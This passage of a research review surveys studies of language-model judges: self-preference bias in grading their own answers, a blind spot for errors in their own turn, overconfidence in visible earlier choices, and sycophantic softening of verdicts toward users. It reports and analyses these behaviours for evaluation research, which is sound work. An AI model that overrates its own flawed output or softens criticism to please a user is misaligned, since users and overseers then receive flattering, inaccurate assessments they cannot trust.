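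The five judges together wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when the assistant gave no account of its checks, and 60% when it gave the longest account. They missed 1.4% of flawed recommendations with no account and none with a detailed one. The value of d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, but it depends on very few misses. A detection rate of exactly 100% would make z infinite, so researchers lower such rates slightly, and the size of d' then depends partly on how much they lower them.

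The judges' stated reasons help explain the shift. When the reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, the judges cited the missing label in about 60% of their wrongful rejections. Adding labels cut the wrongful rejection rate of the most affected judge, a Qwen model, from 96% to 65% for the longest account. A large part of what looked like a stricter threshold was therefore difficulty connecting the evidence to the claim. The wrongful rejections that remained after labelling rose with the length of the account in three of the five judges, while two Claude models barely changed.

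Both studies show that a judge's criterion can shift a lot while its measured sensitivity hardly changes. This makes it plausible that judges apply a lower threshold to favoured texts, but it is not evidence that they do, because neither study varied who wrote the text or what the user believed.

Thakur and colleagues, like most others who test judges, have only the models' answers to work with, but researchers can also look inside a model whose weights are public. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for a simpler judgement, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on six models. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant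 lowered the answers' sensitivity by 0.34 on average. A bias towards answering "human" could not have reversed the order, because it would move the cut-off equally for all texts.

The same method could help with the softened report. If a probe detects the flaw in the Hillside argument equally well with and without the user's remark, but the judge gives a higher mark when the user favours uniforms, then the judge has not overlooked the flaw. That would be evidence against uneven scrutiny, although a lower threshold could still explain the higher mark.

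## Do models overrate their own text?

A judge that prefers its own text may be biased, or its text may be better. Early work on self-preference mostly couldn't separate the two. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections. Each model then chose between one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person. All three tended to prefer their own, most strongly when a person had written the other summary.

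The researchers had no human ratings to show that the summaries were equally good, so a model might have preferred its own because they were better. They partly addressed this by adding up how often each model in a pair preferred its own summaries. If GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's in 70% of cases, an unbiased GPT-4 would prefer its own 70% of the time and an unbiased Llama 2 would prefer its own 30% of the time, for a total of 100%. The total was higher than that for every pair of models. But guessing can also raise the total. If Llama 2 can't tell the summaries apart and guesses, it will choose its own 50% of the time, which brings the total to 120% without any favouritism. Some models may have been guessing, since Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the two summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 did so in 58%.

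### Outside answers and neutral judges

One repair is to use questions with answers that a program can check. Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, short programming tasks and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models. (The number in a name like Qwen2.5-72B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

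The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Most of this preference was justified. For example, when exactly one of the two answers to a mathematics problem was right and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, that answer was correct in 96.6% of cases.

When Qwen2.5-72B had answered a question incorrectly, it chose its own answer over a correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on MMLU. Wei-Lin Chen's team calls this *harmful self-preference*, and it tended to be more common in more capable models.

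Almost all of a judge's votes for itself can be deserved even if it is heavily biased when it is wrong, because the first rate is a share of its votes for itself and the second is a share of the cases where it is wrong. Suppose a model is right and its rival wrong on 90 questions, and the reverse holds on 10. If the model votes for itself on 88 of the 90 and on 8 of the 10, then 92% of its votes for itself are deserved, but it has also voted for itself in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

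For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* (Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as the share of wins a judge gives itself minus the share it gets from three neutral judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B, since it gave itself 52.3% of wins and the neutral judges gave it 54.5%. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would suggest mild self-preference, because Llama gave Qwen just 50.0%.

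Neutral judges are a weaker standard than an answer key. On 100 comparisons, they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance.

The two teams seem to disagree about how model size affects this bias. Zhi-Yuan Chen and his co-authors found the largest bias in the smallest models. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by 2.1. Random guessing could explain much of the bias in small models. If a small model's answers should win 8% of the time but it picks winners at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time and appear to overrate them by 42 points.

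### Votes for another model's wrong answer

Dani Roytburg and colleagues, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the measure into parts that explain the disagreement. Let Acc be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for itself when it deserves to win. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when it deserves to lose. The judge's overall rate of voting for itself is then

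Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP.

Subtracting the rate it deserves, Acc, gives

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP).

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second is the share in which it wrongly rejects it. The two can cancel. A judge with Acc at 0.8, LSP at 0.85 and ILSP at 0.6 has a bias of 0.12 − 0.12, which is zero, although it picks its own answer 60% of the time when that answer is worse. A strong model can have a high ILSP and a low overall bias because its answer is seldom the worse one, so 1 − Acc is small. Wei-Lin Chen's harmful self-preference corresponds to ILSP, and Zhi-Yuan Chen's measure corresponds to the whole of Bias.

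A high ILSP still doesn't show that authorship matters. A model that got a problem wrong may not know how to solve it, and so may not recognise a correct solution. Roytburg and colleagues added a control for this. For each question where the judge's answer was inferior to a reference answer, they found other models' answers that were also inferior to it, and had the judge compare one of them with the same reference. The question is just as hard, but neither answer is the judge's own. The *surplus* is any extra votes the judge gives its own inferior answer compared with the other model's.

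The researchers reran four earlier experiments in this way. Some results are below. The middle column is the first figure minus the surplus.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for others' inferior answers | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
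| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had looked like the most biased judge, appears to have been guessing, because it picks the inferior answer about half the time regardless of who wrote it.

Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The researchers attribute that share to the judges' uncertainty on questions they can't answer well. As support, they report a correlation of 0.85 between how undecided a judge's votes were on its own inferior answers and on other models' inferior answers.

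The surplus varies widely around its average. It is positive and statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task. In those 28 it averages about 10 points, a quarter of the raw figure of 41, though selecting only significant results will have raised that average. In another 21 it is zero or negative, which lowers the overall average. The surplus also tends to grow with model size. On MMLU it rises at every step in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

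The negative results for news summaries need careful interpretation because they come from a rerun of the experiment that made self-preference well known. The rerun compared the reference with summaries by GPT-4 and three newer models, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. A newer model's summary could lose to the reference and still be better than GPT-4's. GPT-4 may therefore have voted more often for the newer models' losing summaries because they were better than its own, which would make its surplus negative even if it had no preference either way. The sample was also small, with 59 usable articles from one collection and 104 from the other. At most, the rerun shows that the original evidence from GPT-4 doesn't establish self-preference.

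Roytburg and colleagues tested the matching in two further ways on the three tasks with checkable answers. They first kept only the comparison texts with the same final answer as the judge's. If a judge votes for its own text only because the answer is 12, it should vote just as often for another text with that answer. But surpluses of 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B remained, so favoring a particular wrong answer can't fully explain these judges' votes. They then kept only the two comparison models closest to the judge in ability. This reduced the first two surpluses to 2.1 and 3.9 points, within the margin of error, but Qwen2.5-72B's stayed at 7.9. Of all the judges in these checks, Qwen2.5-72B perhaps shows the strongest evidence of a real preference for its own text.

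### Ratios on single criteria

Pombal and colleagues used the rubric format, where the false acceptance rate is the share of unmet criteria that a judge marks as met. They divided each judge's rate for its own texts by its average rate for models from other families. A judge that is equally lenient toward all texts therefore gets a ratio of 1. Like any measure based only on false acceptances, the ratio can't distinguish a lower threshold for the judge's own texts from uneven scrutiny.

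The 12 judges included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku. One test used requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. These objective criteria reduced the room for bias but did not remove it. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the median was only 1.07 and the excess was statistically clear for just two.

On programming problems, where each criterion was a hidden test that the program should pass, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests (38%) that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs. The ratio is so high because GPT-5 made few mistakes about other models' code. Claude 4.5 Haiku also passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, but its ratio was only 1.7 because it passed 22% of other models' failures. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge,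 with 97% of its verdicts on code correct. Its 128 mistakes about its own programs hardly affect that figure because it gave about 68,000 verdicts.

The ratio of 20 therefore exaggerates the difference between how GPT-5 and Haiku treat themselves. But the gap is still 36 percentage points for GPT-5 and 16 for Haiku, so the difference is unlikely to be only an effect of taking a ratio.

GPT-5's programs passed 94% of the tests, so the few failures might involve subtler mistakes. To check this, Pombal and his co-authors restricted the comparison to tests that both GPT-5 and one other capable model had failed. The ratio was 5.5 against Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B (an open OpenAI model) and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B, with wide margins of error. This is the study's closest approximation to the control with equally inferior answers.

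However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote its program, it may misread the problem in the same way when it judges, and so accept the program. It might accept another model's program with the same misreading just as readily. GPT-oss-120B was more generous to GPT-5's failed programs (a ratio of 9.0) than to its own (6.0), which suggests that something other than authorship affects the judgments. This could be because the two models, which come from the same developer, share blind spots, or because GPT-5's failures were subtler.

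### Medical criteria and a panel of judges

HealthBench has no program to check its medical criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. GPT-5 passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of other models', a ratio of 1.54, which was again the highest. This gave it an advantage of 4.6 points out of 100 in its own scoring, after allowing for how strict it was with all models. Gemma 3 4B's advantage in its own scoring was almost 11 points.

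Several judges had ratios below 1, meaning that they overrated their own answers less often than unrelated models' answers. The ratio was 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Modest ratios like these depend heavily on how the comparison is made. Haiku's ratio rose to 1.13 against models of similar quality, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to about 1.3 when the researchers removed its own vote from the reference. GPT-5's ratio stayed clearly above 1 in all of these variations.

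Self-preference was also stronger for criteria in the themes of communication and emergency referrals, and slightly stronger for criteria that name a fault. The communication estimate is very imprecise, and a separate label for the quality of communication made no difference. The result is therefore only weak evidence that self-preference may be a problem in essay marking, where clarity and tone count.

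Pombal's team also tried a majority vote among five judges, one from each model family. On code, this panel passed GPT-5's failed programs at 4.2 times the rate for unrelated models, compared with 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the remaining gap may largely reflect mistakes that are hard for any judge to see. The panel's ratios for failed programs by Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick were below 0.5, which is consistent with weaker models making more obvious mistakes. On the checkable instructions, the panel did not reduce the ratio by a statistically clear amount for any of the five judges. A majority vote can't remove errors that most of the judges share, and these judges passed the same failed criteria more often than expected by chance.

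### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies' headline results are far apart partly because they are calculated differently. One study accounts for all but about a tenth of measured self-preference, while the other reports a judge that is 20 times as likely to overlook its own failures. If votes for other models' inferior answers account for 89.6% of the votes for the judge's own, the ratio of the two rates is 1 divided by 0.896, or about 1.12, which is close to the median of 1.07 on checkable instructions. Llama-3.3-70B's 65.4% against 42.1% on MMLU is a ratio of 1.55, almost the same as GPT-5's on medical criteria.

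The controls also differ:

| Study | What the judge's treatment of its own text is compared with | What could still look like self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | The rival text in the pair | Better writing, guessing |
| Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues | Correct answers | Inability to judge questions it got wrong |
| Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues | Verdicts of neutral judges | Guessing, errors by the neutral judges |
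| Roytburg and colleagues | Its votes for other models' inferior answers to the same question | Differences in quality between inferior answers |
| Pombal and colleagues | Its average false acceptance rate for unrelated models | Mistakes that are harder to spot |

Roytburg and colleagues hold the question fixed throughout, so theirs is the stricter test of whether authorship matters. Pombal and colleagues do so only in their follow-up checks on GPT-5, and their main ratios compare failures on different criteria. But they tested more recent and more capable judges, and capable judges also had the larger surpluses in several of Roytburg's tasks. An average over many small models could easily hide a strong preference in a few large ones. The two sets of results are consistent with most judges favouring their own text slightly or not at all, and a few favouring it a good deal. GPT-5's judgement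 of code is the most striking case, but nobody has yet compared how it judges its own program with how it judges another model's program that contains the same mistake.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Developers often have a judge write out its reasoning, called *chain of thought*, before it gives a verdict. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that this reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. But reasoning may help a judge make fewer mistakes about any model's text, not only its own, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control on five judges.

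The effect of reasoning depended on the task. On MMLU, it reduced the surplus for all five judges. Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, although its raw rate of voting for its own inferior answers rose slightly. On code, four of the five surpluses fell. In mathematics, three of the five rose, and Qwen2.5-14B's went from −2.8 points to 18.4. The tests with and without reasoning used different numbers of questions, so small changes mean little, but Qwen2.5-14B's change in mathematics is large.

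Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reasoned about the checkable instructions. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7, with margins of error too wide to show a trend. Sonnet became more accurate with reasoning but less even-handed, as its accuracy rose from 84% in its default setting to 92% and its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. Reasoning may have removed more of its mistakes about other models' texts than about its own.

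### Familiar wording, self-recognition and style

According to Pombal and colleagues, Koki Wataoka and co-authors proposed that judges prefer their own text because it is familiar, and that they favour familiar text whoever wrote it. Familiarity can be measured by *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each word given the words before it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. If familiarity were the full explanation, self-preference should disappear among texts with equally low perplexity.

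Pombal's team took nine judges with public weights and, for each one, divided the texts into four groups by perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group, the ratio was 0.94 for checkable instructions, 1.03 for medical answers and 1.48 for code. Familiarity could therefore account for most of the effect on instructions and medical answers, but not on code. The test is rough because almost all of a judge's own texts fell into the lowest group, and texts within that group can still differ in familiarity.

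A second proposal is that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after further training on 500 examples. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. By "recognise" the researchers mean only that a model can tell its own texts from others, and they make no claim about self-awareness.

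They also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. The labels made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2. A label can therefore sometimes influence a verdict, but this doesn't show that a judge relies on recognizing its own text when there is no label.

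The ratios in Pombal and colleagues show the same pattern. On code, judges had a ratio of 1.88 for their own texts when they recognised them and 0.72 when they didn't. A judge that thinks a program is good might be more likely both to claim it as its own and to pass it, so the correlation could arise without recognition causing the favouritism. On medical answers, the ratio for recognised texts was 1.01, which is almost no favouritism.

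Style is a third possible cause. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both texts in each pair in the same style before the judges compared them. When that style was "attractive", Llama-3.1-8B overrated its own text by 7.2 points, down from 18.7. The content seems to have changed little, so wording probably contributed to the original preference. But some preference remained, and this measure still doesn't separate favouritism from guessing. The researchers also trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same conversations. These models overrated their own text by 2.1 and 1.1 points respectively, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' chat versions, which were trained differently.

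These explanations overlap because a text in a model's usual style is also predictable to that model and easier for it to recognise, so rewording the text changes all three at once. Swapping labels comes closest to isolating the effect of authorship, but the results were mixed.

### Arguments and newer models

None of these five studies tests arguments that the judge wrote. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to persuasive essays, since an essay contains facts and steps of logic that a judge can get wrong, but they didn't test any. An essay may also leave more room for preferences about wording than a mathematics problem does. Such arguments have no answer key, so researchers testing them would have to rely on human experts or neutral judges, or plant faults in the arguments.

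Most of the studies also used older judges. Panickssery's were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The two 2025 teams mainly used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, and Roytburg's reruns used mostly the same ones, with Llama 4 Scout as the newest judge. Only Pombal and colleagues tested a wide range of models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. None of the studies includes a judge released in 2026, and the trends they report leave it unclear what to expect from one. Larger models make fewer mistakes to be biased about, but several of them showed a stronger bias toward the mistakes they did make.

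## Do models catch fewer errors in their own text?

Researchers can test a model's scrutiny by showing it the same flawed text twice and changing only who appears to have written it. Suppose a model reads the Hillside argument in a user's message and replies that a new head teacher might explain the fall in bullying, but then sees the same argument in its own earlier reply and continues without mentioning the flaw. The flaw is equally hard to spot both times, and the first reply shows that the model can spot it. This is more direct evidence of uneven scrutiny than a rating, because a judge might give a 4 whether it missed the flaw or noticed it and let it pass.

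A model that doesn't report an error may still have detected it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and correcting it, and a model may detect an error without correcting it.

### The same error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts come from the user and which from the model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, since revised, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in either the user's part or the model's. In the simplest items, the question might be "What is 1 + 1?" and the planted answer 3. An *external* error appears in the user's message, which the model then answers, while an *internal* error appears in the model's own turn, which the model then continues. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's wrong answer but stopped without correcting the same answer in its own turn.

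Tsui counts how often the model reaches the right final answer and defines

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with internal errors) / (success rate with external errors).

On school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 97.4% of external errors and 65.5% of internal ones. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. A model that did equally well on both kinds of error would have a blind spot of zero.

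The main test covered 14 models with public weights, none of them using extended reasoning. Their average success rates were:

| Dataset | Planted errors | Items | External | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | Slips in trivial tasks, such as naming the letter after A | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| GSM8K-SC | One mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into a solution to a school mathematics problem | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% |
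| PRM800K-SC | Genuine mistakes from model-written mathematics solutions | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across models and datasets. Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, averaged 41.4%. Tsui calls the effect consistent across model families, but Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial slips in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%.

Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also look large when a model rarely corrects anything. Llama-3.1-8B has a blind spot of 89% on PRM800K-SC, where its success rate fell 16 points, from 18.1% to 2.0%. Sonnet 4 has a smaller blind spot on the trivial slips, 57%, but its success rate there fell 57 points.

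Four of the models also took tests outside mathematics. Their blind spot averaged 78% on tracking shuffled objects and 48% on logical deduction, which is the closest of these tasks to assessing an argument.

The wording of the replies supports the same conclusion. Words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However", were 179.5% more frequent after external errors than after internal ones on GSM8K-SC, and 73.6% more frequent on PRM800K-SC. Counting these words roughly measures how often models object, though "but" has many other uses.

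Every item contains an error, so the benchmark has no equivalent of the true acceptance rate. A model would also show a blind spot if it examined its own text and the user's equally well but was less willing to interrupt itself than to contradict a user. Willingness to object isn't enough on the mathematics problems, because the model must also find the right answer, but it could help a model that already sees the error.

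### Planted errors and natural errors

Tsui also collected mathematical and factual errors that three small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

This is consistent with the 64.5%, because the two figures are shares of different totals. Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 planted errors in a user's message and 28 of the same 100 in its own turn. Its blind spot is 65%, which is the drop from 80 to 28 as a share of the 80 corrections it can demonstrably make. Now suppose the model corrects 8 of 100 errors that it made itself when they appear in a user's message. The 8% is a share of all its errors, including those on problems it can't solve wherever the error appears.

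The blind-spot formula would be useless for the natural errors. Tsui selected errors that the models had failed to correct, so the internal success rate is zero by definition. The blind spot would therefore be 100% even if a model corrected only one external error.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. I would be more cautious, because a model that fails a problem once may solve it on a second attempt even if the error stays in the same place. Ruling this out would have required also giving the models a second attempt with the error still in their own turn. The low figures fit Roytburg and colleagues' finding that judges' votes for their own inferior answers mostly reflected difficulty with the question.

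### Training, internal activity and "Wait"

Tsui's main explanation is that the training data for chat models rarely includes examples of someone making a mistake and then correcting it. In five widely used collections of training conversations, the median answer contains no correction words. In two collections of long reasoning written by models, the medians are 30 and 170.

To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, the success rate with internal errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, while the rate with external errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That fall slightly exaggerates the improvement in the ratio between the two rates, but most of the improvement comes from the higher success rate with internal errors. Over 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to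 have learned a habit of correction that carries over between subjects.

That habit may not extend to errors a model makes by itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. Performance did not improve significantly even on simple tasks, and a model that caught its own error often repeated it anyway. Wu and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the difference between artificial errors and the models' own. Tsui's training examples came from actual reasoning, which may explain why they worked, but Tsui's test after training again used planted errors.

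Tsui also recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each planted error, both when the error was in the model's own turn and when it was in the user's message. The average difference is a *conversational-role direction*, a pattern of activity that distinguishes the two positions. Subtracting a multiple of it while the model processes an error in its own turn moves the activity towards what it would be if the error were in the user's message.

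With three times the average difference, Llama corrected 25.8% of internal errors on GSM8K-SC, up from 1.9%. A random change of the same size had no effect. With five times the difference, Llama occasionally produced the marker that opens a new reply before it corrected the error, as if its own text had come from a user. The direction also improved correction on the other datasets, but had no measurable effect for Qwen on the trivial slips, where its blind spot was already small. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the two roles affects correction, at least in small models.

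Tsui got better results with a much simpler intervention, adding the word "Wait" after the internal error and letting the model continue. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without further training. Success rates with internal errors rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on SCLI5, from 18.3% to 79.6% on GSM8K-SC, and from 20.0% to 50.4% on PRM800K-SC. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

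"Wait" hardly moved the models' activity along the conversational-role direction, so it must work largely through some other mechanism. It may also work partly as a hint that something is wrong. Because all the texts contain errors, the benchmark can't be used to measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. One would need to know that before adding the word to a judge's prompt.

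### A proposed mathematical cause

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a theory of why the blind spot arises. A model's internal state changes with each word it writes. For each step t, a matrix Jₜ describes how a small disturbance in the state carries over from the step before. The product of these matrices, F, describes how the disturbance changes over the whole text. Its *spectral radius*, ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, the factors by which F stretches or shrinks certain directions. If F acts repeatedly, a disturbance dies away when ρ is below 1 and can grow when ρ is above 1.

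Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot occurs if and only if ρ ≥ 1. In that case, an error would persist or grow in the model's state until it matched the model's expectations. They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two conventional chat models with large blind spots, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with small ones.

The theory runs into trouble when it comes to "Wait". Petrova and Vejsiu say that a correction word works if its strength κ, the relative size of the change it makes to the model's state, satisfies

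κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

They estimate κ at 0.243 for "Wait" and compare it with the threshold for ρ = 0.95, which is 0.026. But by their first claim, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. Where there is a blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call it "vacuous" in that range. Their proof also derives an upper limit on κ, but they state it as a lower limit in the theorem.

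The theory doesn't fit the original experiment well either. It relies on a contrast between external errors, which enter as fixed text, and internal errors, which arise in the model's state, but Tsui's planted errors are fixed text in both positions. The reported correlation may be worth pursuing, but the theory doesn't yet explain the blind spot or the effect of "Wait".

### From continuing a text to judging it

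Tsui claims an effect of conversational role, not authorship, because the models hadn't written the planted errors. But changing the role also changes the text's position in the conversation, and the design can't separate the two. It also changes the task. A user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 invites a reply, whereas a model partway through its own answer hasn't been asked to check what came before.

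When models are explicitly asked to judge, the results are mixed. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated the same code as more correct when it appeared in their own turn than in a user's message. The effect was stronger when the models had actually written the code, but telling them they had written it made little difference. Placement can therefore affect a model's rating even when the model has to give a verdict, and actual authorship seems to add to the effect.

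Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found a much smaller difference. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, either in the session that had produced the text or in a fresh session that contained only the text. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported faults that were real. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, a difference well within chance. Only a second review in the same session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. The evidence is weak because scores varied widely between runs and Song had to exclude one run whose records could not be verified.

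Reasoning before answering has a larger effect. In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better with internal errors than with external ones. Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% on internal errors with reasoning turned off and 84.3% with it turned on. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a reasoning judge would treat its own argument.

### When a model can see its earlier answer

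A judge may also have to reconsider its own earlier verdict. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, chose between two answers. It then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and made a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was left blank. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

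Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new evidence about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The stated author mattered here, unlike in the code ratings of Khullar and colleagues. One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues labeled the model's own earlier answer as another model's, while the code experiment labeled text in a user's message as the model's own.

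In a further test, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was displayed. A model can evidently reject an obvious error attributed to it when asked for a final decision.

Kumaran's team also compared the changes in confidence with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct change for advice of known accuracy. If a model's confidence in its first answer is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its new confidence should be

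p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, confidence should fall to 0.63 if the adviser disagrees and rise to 0.90 if the adviser agrees. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's changes in confidence were on average 2.58 times the correct size after opposing advice and 1.095 times after supporting advice. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 0.37 or rise to about 0.91, so one disagreement would be enough to make it switch answers.

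When the model could see its answer, opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, even after an adjustment for the boost from seeing the answer. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight. All three models, and OpenAI's o1-preview, changed their answers less often when they could see them. But with opposing advice, GPT-4o still switched in 83.8% of cases when its answer was visible, compared with 87.9% when it was hidden.

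Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models showed no confirmation bias in this experiment, meaning that they did not give extra weight to evidence supporting their choice. The conclusion is best supported when the models' answers were hidden from them. When Gemma could see its answer and the advice agreed with it, its confidence was already mostly above 0.9, so any extra weight would have been hard to detect.

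## Do models favour arguments the user agrees with?

In ordinary use, a model often learns what the user thinks of a text before judging it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported an early test of how such remarks affect a model's feedback. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments and poems written by a language model and on solutions to mathematics problems. Each assistant commented first without any hint of the user's opinion, then again with an added sentence saying that the user really liked the text, really disliked it, wrote it or did not write it.

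GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. The *feedback positivity* of a remark such as "I really like the argument" is the share of texts for which the new comment was more positive. The overall measure of sycophancy is the feedback positivity when the user seems to like the text minus the feedback positivity when the user seems to dislike it. The assistants often gave more positive comments when the user liked or had written the text, and more negative ones when the user disliked it.

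This measure can't distinguish a softened report from a changed assessment. Suppose an assistant first says the argument is weak because the fall in bullying at Hillside may have other causes. After the user says they like the argument, the assistant might praise its clear structure and then suggest considering other causes, or it might call the argument strong and never mention other causes. GPT-4 would count either reply as more positive, although only the first mentions the flaw. The measure also records how often comments became more positive but not by how much, so a slightly warmer opening sentence on every text would give a positivity of 100%.

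### A verdict on a stranger and a reply to the user

A later study, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026), compares the judgements themselves. It uses 200 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers got an independent verdict by showing a model the post with a request such as "Please evaluate the narrator's actions in the situation described below" and taking the majority verdict across five wordings. They also sent the post alone, as if the user were telling their own story, to get a user-facing reply.

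GPT-4.1 then labelled each reply by whether it assigned the poster any blame, including partial or implied blame. Its instructions were to ignore tone, politeness and empathy, so gently worded blame still counted. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Blamed the poster independently | Of these, no blame in the reply to the user | Shifts in the other direction |
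|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 175 posts | 81 (46.3%) | 1 of 25 |
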